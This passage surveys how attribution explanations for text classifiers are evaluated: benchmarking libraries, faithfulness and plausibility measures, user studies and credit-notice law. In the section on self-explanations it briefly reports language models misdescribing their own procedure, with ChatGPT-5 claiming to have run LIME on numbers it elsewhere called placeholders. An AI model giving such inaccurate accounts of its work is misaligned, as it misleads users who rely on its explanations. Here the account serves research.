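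Developers can even produce agreement on purpose, using the training method in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) to control how much a model's explanations disagree. The resulting model may be simpler, in which case the attribution methods could agree because they are all correct. On a linear model with a baseline of zero, for instance, many of them give the same correct scores. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the scores are correct or the training has only made them match.

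Disagreement between methods also does not prove that any of them is wrong. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give different scores on the three-token classifier, but each score correctly measures the quantity its method defines. Neely and colleagues make the related point that using agreement as a test assumes a single ideal ranking that every method should recover. Many rankings may be equally defensible, especially for sentence pairs, where a contradiction depends on two words and neither is clearly more important.

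Practitioners still have to choose between explanations that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 12 of whom they had also interviewed, pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features. Participants could pick one explanation or say that it depends. In pairs they judged to disagree, they picked KernelSHAP 67% of the times it appeared, compared with 7% for gradient × input. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better.

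Choosing between explanations by intuition uses plausibility to judge faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. Neely and colleagues nevertheless recommend a similar approach, in which people check whether explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. If a model has learned a shortcut, this check would favour the explanation that hides the shortcut.

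## What benchmarking frameworks do and what they have found

Benchmarking frameworks are software libraries that run several attribution methods on the same classifier, score the resulting explanations on several measures and print the scores in a table. When the methods give conflicting explanations, practitioners can use the scores, rather than intuition, to decide which method to rely on.

### One run of a framework

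With ferret, explaining and scoring a single sentence takes about ten lines of code. A run over a dataset has six steps:

1. Load a trained classifier and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.
2. Load the texts, with human rationales if the run is to measure plausibility, and choose the class to explain.
3. Run every attribution method on every text.
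4. Score each attribution on each measure.
5. Average each measure over the texts, which leaves a table with one row per method.
6. Rank the methods in each column.

Scoring an attribution can take longer than producing it. ferret computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency at ten rationale lengths each, which takes up to 20 model runs per attribution, whereas a gradient method produces an attribution with one forward and one backward pass. Computing the correlation with leave-one-out scores adds one run per token, although all attribution methods can share those runs.

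Users can also choose a method based on a single text, as Attanasio and colleagues did when they chose Partition SHAP for the nap sentence. Picking the best-scoring of six attributions is a smaller version of Hase and colleagues' search, in which selection alone produced near-perfect sufficiency. A method that scores best on one sentence therefore needs to be tested on others.

### What the tools contain

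ferret and EvalxNLP are both built for transformer text classifiers. They overlap on plausibility but share no faithfulness measure.

| | ferret | EvalxNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods | Gradient and integrated gradients (each with or without multiplication by the input), LIME, Partition SHAP | Saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, LIME, Partition SHAP, SHAP-IQ |
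| Faithfulness | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, correlation with leave-one-out scores | Soft comprehensiveness, soft sufficiency, AUC-TP, N-AUC |
| Plausibility | IOU, token F1, AUPRC | IOU-F1, token F1, AUPRC |
| Complexity | None | Entropy, Gini index |
| Annotated data | HateXplain, Movie Reviews, SST | HateXplain, Movie Reviews, e-SNLI |

Dhaini and colleagues chose the soft measures because they consider it inaccurate to remove tokens entirely. The evidence for the soft versions is modest, since they scored a real attribution above a random one only about half the time in Zhao and Aletras's test. Unlike the other rationales, ferret's rationales for SST are derived with a heuristic from annotators' sentiment ratings of phrases.

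EvalxNLP can also send the attribution scores to a language model, Llama-3.3-70B by default, which describes them in ordinary sentences. The instructions limit the model to describing the scores, because its own explanation of the prediction might be unfaithful. The library's measures apply only to token scores, so they would not detect a mistake in the description.

More general toolkits require more work from the user. According to Dhaini and colleagues, Captum has 22 attribution methods but only two measures, infidelity and sensitivity, and no built-in benchmarking. Inseq explains models that generate text and has no built-in measures. M4 tests faithfulness on images and text but not plausibility or complexity. OpenXAI and Quantus cover several types of data but have no measures specific to text. Attanasio and colleagues, however, describe OpenXAI as a tool for tabular data. To use OpenXAI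 or Quantus with a text classifier, a user would probably have to supply the human rationales and decide how to remove a word.

### EvalxNLP's case study

Dhaini and colleagues demonstrated EvalxNLP on Movie Reviews, with an XLM-RoBERTa model fine-tuned for sentiment. The table gives six of their nine measures, with the best score in each column in bold. They treat lower scores as better for soft sufficiency, AUC-TP and N-AUC.

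| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency | AUC-TP | N-AUC | Gini index | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | **0.251** | **0.0015** | 0.501 | 0.956 | 0.292 | 0.295 |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.185 | 0.0911 | 0.491 | 0.937 | 0.285 | 0.296 |
| Gradient × input | 0.119 | 0.0142 | 0.497 | 0.939 | 0.508 | 0.293 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.118 | 0.0473 | 0.515 | 0.947 | 0.426 | **0.316** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 | 0.0091 | 0.508 | 0.891 | **0.515** | 0.294 |
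| Guided backpropagation | 0.096 | 0.0132 | 0.503 | 0.905 | 0.492 | 0.297 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.0180 | 0.510 | **0.882** | 0.492 | 0.295 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.0022 | **0.488** | 0.920 | 0.423 | 0.294 |

Partition SHAP scores best on all three plausibility measures, and integrated gradients scores best on both complexity measures. In Dhaini and colleagues' table, saliency scores best on the soft faithfulness measures, LIME leads on AUC-TP, and DeepLIFT leads only on N-AUC. DeepLIFT ranks seventh of eight methods on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency, which contradicts their statement that it is the most faithful method, particularly on the soft measures.

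Saliency's lead on soft comprehensiveness may not mean much. Saliency and SHAP-IQ score highest on this measure, but their attributions are also the least concentrated, with Gini indices below 0.30, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for the other six methods. The bias that Huang and Chan found would produce this pattern. In a flat attribution, most scores are close to the highest one, so after scaling, the test masks more of the text. This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't report how much text the test masked for each method. The explanation also doesn't fit SHAP-IQ's soft sufficiency score, which is the worst of the eight even though the same bias should improve it.

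It is unclear whether higher or lower scores are better in the soft sufficiency column. Zhao and Aletras defined the measure so that higher is better, but Dhaini and colleagues mark lower as better and refer readers to the original papers for the formulas. If the library uses the original formula, the ranking in that column is reversed. SHAP-IQ would then be first and saliency last, so saliency would be the method that doesn't fit. DeepLIFT isn't first in either case.

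The unrounded scores suggest that the case study used fewer reviews than the full dataset of 2,000 that the paper reports. Every AUC-TP score is a whole multiple of 1/1,990, which is consistent with 199 reviews and ten masking steps, and the standard test set has 199 reviews. Every N-AUC score is a whole multiple of 1/476, or 1/(4 × 119). If the library measured accuracy with 0%, 10% and 20% of the tokens dropped, this denominator means that the classifier never got more than 119 of the 199 reviews (60%) right.

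If this reconstruction is correct, the differences in faithfulness are tiny. DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients on N-AUC would disappear if the classifier classified two more reviews correctly with 10% of the tokens dropped. On AUC-TP, the best and worst methods differ by about five reviews out of 199, averaged over the masking levels. The low accuracy would also weaken the plausibility results, because the human rationales justify the correct label and the model would have predicted a different one for at least 40% of the reviews.

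It is unclear whether a token F1 of 0.29 is good. Seven methods that compute their scores very differently are within 0.005 of each other, which could mean that all seven do about as well as random scores would. The case study has no random baseline. Partition SHAP's 0.316 stands out from the rest, but the table gives no margin of error.

Integrated gradients produces the simplest explanations of the methods compared, but even these are too complex for any reader to take in as a whole. If the model cut each review to 512 tokens, the entropy of these explanations is about the same as that of attribution spread evenly over 330 tokens, compared with about 490 for saliency.

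### Why larger comparisons reach opposite verdicts

Atanasova and colleagues compared gradient, perturbation and surrogate methods on three datasets (e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and tweets labelled for sentiment) and three architectures (BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM). They trained each model five times from different random seeds. Besides agreement with human rationales and AUC-TP, they measured three less common properties:

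- **Confidence indication:** how accurately one can predict the model's confidence from the difference between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
- **Rationale consistency:** whether two copies of a model that process a text similarly, judging by their internal activations, also receive similar explanations. The comparison includes copies with random weights.
- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that one model processes similarly receive similar explanations.

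They rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The table shows the averages for BERT, with gradient vectors reduced to their norm or their mean.

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | **0.754** |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Saliency, norm | 0.781 | **0.687** | 0.696 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
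| Guided backpropagation, norm | 0.782 | 0.676 | 0.685 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.287 |
| LIME | **0.809** | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

A gradient-based method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and LIME ranked first in two. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best. The exception is confidence indication, where LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion did better, which is unsurprising because these methods compute their scores from changes in the model's output.

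The conclusion holds only with the right setting, because switching gradient × input from the norm to the mean moves the method from near the top of the table to near the bottom. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Positive and negative entries may also cancel. Saliency hardly changes between the two settings, which would make sense if the software takes absolute values before averaging.

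On Movie Reviews, random scores had a better average than four of the nine real variants, so an average of 0.48 means little without a baseline. Those four variants aren't necessarily less faithful than random scores, because the average combines five properties.

Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025) favour LIME in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*. They tested six methods on film reviews and tweets, using five models that ranged from TinyBERT (14.5 million parameters) to the much larger DeBERTa-xlarge. They measured agreement with human rationales, robustness to small changes in the text, consistency between training runs, and contrastivity, meaning how much the scores for one class differ from those for another.

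LIME had the highest agreement with people in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, reaching 0.97 for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews. Attention weights ranked first on robustness and consistency in all ten combinations, and layer-wise relevance propagation ranked first on contrastivity in eight. LIME ranked second on robustness in all ten, so it performs well overall by these measures, but it usually ranks first only on human agreement.

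Attention appears to score highest on consistency because of how the metric is defined. Mersha and colleagues take pairs of models trained from different seeds and correlate the distance between their attention weights with the distance between their explanations. When the explanations are themselves attention weights, this correlates a quantity with itself, and the score is 0.9999 for every model.

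Robustness is the average change in a word's score after an edit to the text, so it depends on the scale of the scores. Attention weights add up to 1, so in a text of 500 tokens they average 0.002. For TinyBERT on film reviews, attention's robustness score is also 0.002. Unless the researchers rescaled the weights, this seemingly negligible change could be as large as a typical weight. In a tweet of 20 tokens, where weights average 0.05, the same change would be minor.

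The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Only Atanasova and colleagues included a removal test, so Mersha and colleagues' result for LIME is weak evidence about faithfulness. Even the consistency measures differ, because one uses the model's activations and the other uses its attention weights.

The human judgements differ too. Atanasova and colleagues used the words or phrases that annotators had already marked as rationales in their datasets. Mersha and colleagues had three machine-learning experts rank the important words in 100 texts per dataset. A ranking is a stricter target than a set of marked words, and experts may not choose the words that ordinary annotators would.

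How a study combines gradient entries into one score may matter most. Mersha and colleagues tested only one plain gradient method, gradient × input, and its agreement with people was 0.07 to 0.40. In Atanasova and colleagues' study, gradient × input agreed best with people on BERT when they used the norm, but was close to the level of an untrained model when they used the mean. If Mersha and colleagues averaged or summed the entries, that would explain much of the conflict over gradients. Testing both settings on the same texts would show whether it does.

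ferret's demonstrations favour a third method, SHAP, on faithfulness. Attanasio and colleagues write that specific methods "provide consistently better explanations", but their evidence is the nap sentence and ten HateXplain posts. Suppose one method beats another on eight of ten posts. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, and with several methods and six measures to compare, a few such splits are likely.

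### Token pairs and spans

Most benchmarks score single tokens, which may be too limited for tasks that depend on relations between two texts. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024; reprinted in Sun's 2026 thesis) compares three forms of explanation: single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of longer spans. Each pair has one part from each text, such as the premise and the hypothesis. The spans come from a clustering algorithm that groups strongly interacting tokens in a network of token pairs.

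A fair comparison has to control for length, because the top span pair contains many more words than the top token. For each text, Sun and colleagues counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs, then took enough tokens or token pairs to reach the same number. They ran BERT and BART on SNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and built each form of explanation separately from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which gave 12 cases.

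| Measure | Single tokens | Token pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Best in 7 of 12 cases | Best in 5 | Never best |
| Sufficiency | Best in 3 | Rarely best | Best in 7 |
| Agreement with human annotations | Often below random | Higher than single tokens | Higher than single tokens |
| Complexity | Similar to span pairs | Most complex | Similar to single tokens |

Sun and colleagues infer a trade-off between comprehensiveness and plausibility. They suggest that spans lower comprehensiveness because they include words that don't affect the prediction, but help sufficiency because the extra context makes the remaining text more meaningful. Using spans may also raise plausibility scores, since annotators often mark whole phrases. An explanation made of phrases is likely to resemble their annotations even if the method for selecting the phrases is flawed. Randomly placed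 spans of the same lengths would be a good control.

Comparisons with the random baseline also showed failures that are not visible in the rankings. Token pairs built from integrated gradients mostly did worse than random tokens on comprehensiveness. On FEVER, which has longer inputs, pairs and spans often did no better than random tokens on sufficiency.

Another chapter of Sun's thesis tests whether attributions show which passage a language model took its answer from. The researchers gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. In one example, the model had learned the answer "Havana", but the passage says "Accra". If the model answers "Accra", it must have used the passage, so a good attribution should highlight that word. Other tests added an irrelevant passage or a second contradictory one.

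Across four datasets and five models, widely used techniques such as gradient-based methods indicated the source poorly, even though they can score well on faithfulness. MechLight, the researchers' own method, usually gave the best results. It traces the attention heads that carry information from the passages. But all the methods tended to favour certain positions in the text, and their results depended on the text's length.

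### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can assign importance scores to words when asked, with almost no extra computation. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared these self-explanations with post-hoc methods. Entity resolution is a text classification task in which the model decides whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether listings for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 refer to one camera. The study covered ten datasets and three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B).

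For the self-explanations, each model was prompted to give its prediction, a score for each feature, and a counterfactual, which is a changed pair of records that would reverse the prediction. The features were either whole fields, such as the price, or single words. The post-hoc methods included LEMON, which is a version of LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from a third record into one record of the pair until the prediction changes.

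Teofili and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the top features and calculating the area under the F1 curve, as AUC-TP does. The table shows the ranges they report.

| Measure | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that reverse the verdict, whole fields | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

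Every difference between a self-explanation and a post-hoc method was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the post-hoc methods may owe part of their advantage to their similarity to the tests. LEMON finds important features by masking or replacing them, which resembles the faithfulness test. CERTA searches for changes that reverse the model's prediction and, as expected, all of its counterfactuals do so.

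The self-explanations have other problems that don't depend on a removal test. Changing only the style of the prompt changed the ranking of the fields. Kendall's τ between the rankings was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama and about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. When the researchers asked for the procedure behind the scores, ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but in several cases it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described an informal rule and said it had not run the full LIME algorithm. Llama gave different procedures for different records in the same dataset.

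Post-hoc methods need far more computation, because every altered record requires another call to the language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects self-explanations from three prompts, keeps the features that appear in them most often, and lets the post-hoc method alter only those. With CERTA, this changed the faithfulness score by 0.01 on average. Teofili and colleagues report a reduction of up to a factor of 10 in the abstract, but 10 to 100 times fewer tokens in the results section. Even the smaller reduction makes post-hoc explanation more practical for large models. However, Ellmer may leave out a feature that the model relies on but that never appears in its self-explanations.

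### What a sound comparison reports

A random baseline should select as many tokens as the explanation it is compared with. *ICE* draws 50 random sets of that size for each text and reports a win rate, the share of sets that the explanation beats. In one example, the explanation of a positive review consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping only those two words preserves the prediction better than 46 of the 50 random sets do, a win rate of 92%.

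Replacing the other words with words from other reviews, instead of deleting them, lowers that win rate to 68%. The difference can be much larger over a whole dataset. For Llama 3.2's attention weights on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, while for Qwen 2.5 it was about 77% with both. The result for Qwen is therefore more trustworthy, but a comparison that used only deletion would have ranked Llama above Qwen.

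In *ICE*'s tests of attention and gradient explanations on English texts, the average win rate with deletion was below 50% in 18 of 56 configurations. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18. *ICE* describes these explanations as worse than random, but six of the 18 had win rates between 47% and 50%, and some of those may be no worse than random because a tie counts as a loss. Confidence intervals are needed to distinguish such cases from GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, which had a win rate of 29.5%.

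Results can vary with the texts in the sample and with the seed used to train the model. *ICE* resamples the texts to compute its confidence intervals, which accounts only for variation between texts. Measuring variation between seeds requires training several copies of the model, as Atanasova and colleagues did. Comparing methods text by text also helps, because some texts are hard for every method. In November 2026, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* used such paired tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, and found that two versions of Shapley values beat leave-one-out on all three of its faithfulness measures. In one case, a model predicted with 98.7% confidence that a patient with signs of a stroke needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered that confidence by less than 0.01, so leave-one-out ranked filler words highly, while Shapley-type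 methods ranked the main signs of stroke first.

The results for each measure should stay in separate columns, because a ranking by average score can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method P scores 0.30 on one measure and 0.50 on another, and method Q scores 0.20 and 0.60, with higher scores better on both. If each measure is rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, P and Q both average 0.50. Adding a third method that scores 0 and 0.55 puts Q ahead of P, by 0.83 to 0.50. If the third method scores 0.25 and 0 instead, P is ahead of Q, by 0.92 to 0.50, although the explanations from P and Q are the same in every case.

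## Whether the explanations help the people who use them

People can enjoy using an explanation tool even when they misread its heatmaps and it doesn't improve their decisions, so researchers need to test enjoyment, comprehension and decision quality separately.

### What people say they like

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a classifier that marks product reviews as fake or genuine. One kind highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The other was a short list of reasons from a language model. The researchers had based the model's instructions on interviews with ten people about how they judge reviews.

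Participants preferred the written reasons on all six ratings, with averages from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction on a scale from −2 to 2. Five of the ratings were so closely correlated (0.99 between satisfaction and understandability) that they may reflect little more than one overall preference.

The study did not test whether participants became better at spotting fake reviews, or whether the written explanations reflected what influenced the classifier. One example raises doubts about the explanations. The language model's explanation lists awkward punctuation as a sign of a fake, but the highlighted version of the same review has no capitals or full stops. If the classifier received the text in that form, the punctuation can't have influenced it. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness, and warn that explanations can be persuasive but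 poorly founded.

Dhaini and colleagues surveyed 20 people about the EvalxNLP library as a whole. Average ratings were above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. Participants with more experience in language processing found the results easier to interpret, but those with less experience gave higher ratings on the other criteria. Only 11 had used similar tools and could compare EvalxNLP with them. The survey predates the library's module that uses a language model to describe scores in words, so that module has not been tested with users.

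A survey like this can show that an interface is confusing, but not that an explanation is wrong. If the library replaced its attribution scores with random numbers, it would be just as easy to run. People can also find a results table easy to interpret and still misread it, as Dhaini and colleagues did when they named DeepLIFT the most faithful method.

### How people read highlighted words

People can misread a heatmap even when every score in it is correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with words shaded by random scores because the study was about readers rather than models. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important one word had been to the model.

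The shade of a word had by far the largest effect on its rating, but several things that should not have mattered also had an effect:

- **Word length:** Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters, then fell. A longer word fills a larger coloured box.
- **Sentence length:** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Sentiment:** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what they would have considered important themselves.
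- **Other words' shades:** A word got a lower rating if more of the other words in the sentence were darker.
- **Practice:** Ratings rose over the course of the session.

One participant gave a coloured full stop only a 3, unsure why it would matter "even though the AI coded it as red color".

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and once with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, while the other effects appeared in only one or two. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with SHAP scores on Wikipedia sentences, and showed that neighbouring words also affect the ratings. These studies show that readers can judge two equally shaded words differently. They can't measure how wrong readers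 are, because no shade has a correct rating on a seven-point scale.

Bar charts removed the word-length effect, probably because they give every word the same space. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies.

### Predicting what the model will do

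An explanation that improves someone's understanding of a model should help them predict its output. Researchers call this predictability simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with two tests. The forward test has four steps:

1. Users study 16 examples with the model's predictions and the correct labels.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new examples.
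3. They study the first 16 again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new examples again.

In the counterfactual test, users see an example, the model's prediction and an edited version of the example. They predict the model's output for the edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. In both tests, the model is right on half the original examples and wrong on the other half, so users cannot succeed just by working out the correct label.

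The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified the sentiment of film-review sentences, and the other used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The text model was a recurrent network, not a transformer. Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the text model's outputs and 70.7% of the tabular model's. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, with 95% margins of error.

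| Explanation | Text | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction) | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype (a similar example) | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary (edits that reverse the prediction) | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on tabular data clearly improved accuracy. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error on text are also too wide to rule out a useful effect, since LIME's effect on accuracy could be anywhere from a 9-point drop to an 11-point gain.

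One example shows how LIME can help users predict a model's output. The model classed "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". The edited version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". Five of six users who saw LIME or prototype explanations correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, compared with three before they saw the explanations. For another sentence, changing words reversed the prediction, but LIME had given every word a weight below 0.04, so users had no reason to expect the reversal.

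Users also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, despite its negligible effect on accuracy. Across all the methods, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Preference ratings like those in Naveed and colleagues' study may therefore be weak evidence of whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output.

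Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave users more opportunity to learn. Their 173 participants worked with models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. During training, they could edit a review and watch the prediction and the highlighted words change. In the test, without any highlights, they tried to make the model less confident about new reviews by editing them, while preserving what each review said about the stay. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

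| Explanation during training | Model's predictions guessed correctly | Predictions reversed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same weights, plus the 20 strongest words for each class | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

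No explanation significantly improved users' guesses. The lists of strongest words clearly helped with editing, but the effect of the weights alone was not significant at the 5% level. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible, raising the share of reversed predictions from 15.0% to 23.6%. Attributions for individual reviews may help someone edit those reviews without showing them how the model behaves in general. The word lists describe general patterns, and they worked on BERT even though they came from a simpler model.

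### Guessing the label from a few words

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested something like sufficiency on people. Its 800 crowdworkers guessed the labels of film reviews and news items from the words that an attribution method ranked highest for a BERT classifier. These words stayed in their original positions, and dots replaced the others. Five workers judged each version, which counted as correct only if the right label got more votes than any other answer, including "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of 100 film reviews that workers classified correctly and an overall score that gives more weight to harder settings.

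| Method | Top 5 words | Top 40 words | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 87 | 82.3 |
| Gradient | 75 | 85 | 79.5 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 84 | 78.5 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 78 | 66.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 67 | 53.5 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52 | 52.1 |
| Random words | 25 | 54 | 42.9 |
| LIME | 30 | 44 | 39.0 |

Integrated gradients also did best on news. Lu and colleagues report that their results differ from those of automatic measures. LIME, for example, did worse than random words here, but clearly beat random scores when DeYoung and colleagues removed words from film reviews. The settings may partly explain the difference. Lu and colleagues used the software's defaults, and Bastings and colleagues found in their shortcut tests that LIME needs many samples to work well.

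The disagreement is also unsurprising because workers had to guess the correct label, not the model's prediction. A method that correctly identified a planted token such as "#0" would not help them. The test therefore measures whether people recognise the selected words as evidence, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Even similar tests with people can give conflicting results. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), annotators guessed labels better from words selected by attention than from words selected by gradients. But they saw the words in a shuffled cloud, without the clues that their original positions provide.

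### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people are slow and expensive (Arora and colleagues' cost about $4,000), so some researchers now use language models as the test subjects. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well a language model could predict another model's output when given explanations. Among the attribution-based explanations, those that pointed to whole sentences helped most. Those that pointed to single words made almost no difference or lowered accuracy, often because the words lacked context. There were only very small gains when a language model rewrote the top evidence in fluent prose. That result gives some reason to doubt that EvalxNLP's module will help users much, but people may respond differently.

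*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanations. For example, it might predict the output correctly from the text alone, which would make a useful explanation appear to add nothing. Such tests can help researchers decide which explanations to try on people, but they can't replace a user study.

### Which criterion suits which user

A developer looking for a spurious cue needs a faithful explanation, even if it looks odd. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize faithfulness when debugging a model. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation that highlights the right symptoms could lead the clinician to trust a diagnosis that the model based on other evidence.

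Lay users face the same danger and are often less able to check the prediction themselves. *HoT* (2025) asked people to verify language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Highlighting the supporting facts made people about 15 seconds faster on average, but also more likely to accept an answer. These highlights came from the language model's own output, so they were not attribution scores. The result still suggests testing attributions by comparing how often people accept wrong predictions with and without the explanation, since average satisfaction or speed would not reveal this harm.

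The same explanation can help one user and mislead another. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) includes a task in which people see only the evidence for a prediction and guess the class. When the model is wrong, the explanation method gets a better score if people guess the same wrong class. Such an explanation can help a developer understand the error, but it could also persuade a customer to believe the wrong prediction.

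### Notices to rejected loan applicants

US law settles some of these choices for credit decisions. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues use these rejection notices as a case study, but it concerns tabular data, such as an applicant's credit history, rather than text.

The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application. But the rules don't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, so a lender has to decide what counts as a faithful notice.

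Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure compares an applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among groups of related features, and names the groups with the largest shares.

The law requires the notice to explain why the lender rejected the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they fell short. Both are reasons to choose a reference profile that compares them with someone who only just qualified, and one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its published illustration uses a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

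They don't settle how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries add to the score independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
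| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem. But if either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would be assigned zero effect, as with the two occurrences of "great" in the invented function. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using Shapley values must justify choosing which reasons to disclose by dividing joint effects among factors, and must explain how the resulting notice helps applicants.

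The same question about interactions applies to text classifiers, but choosing a reference is harder. A lender can compare a rejected applicant with one who barely qualified, but a platform that removes a post would first have to decide which acceptable version of the post to compare it with.
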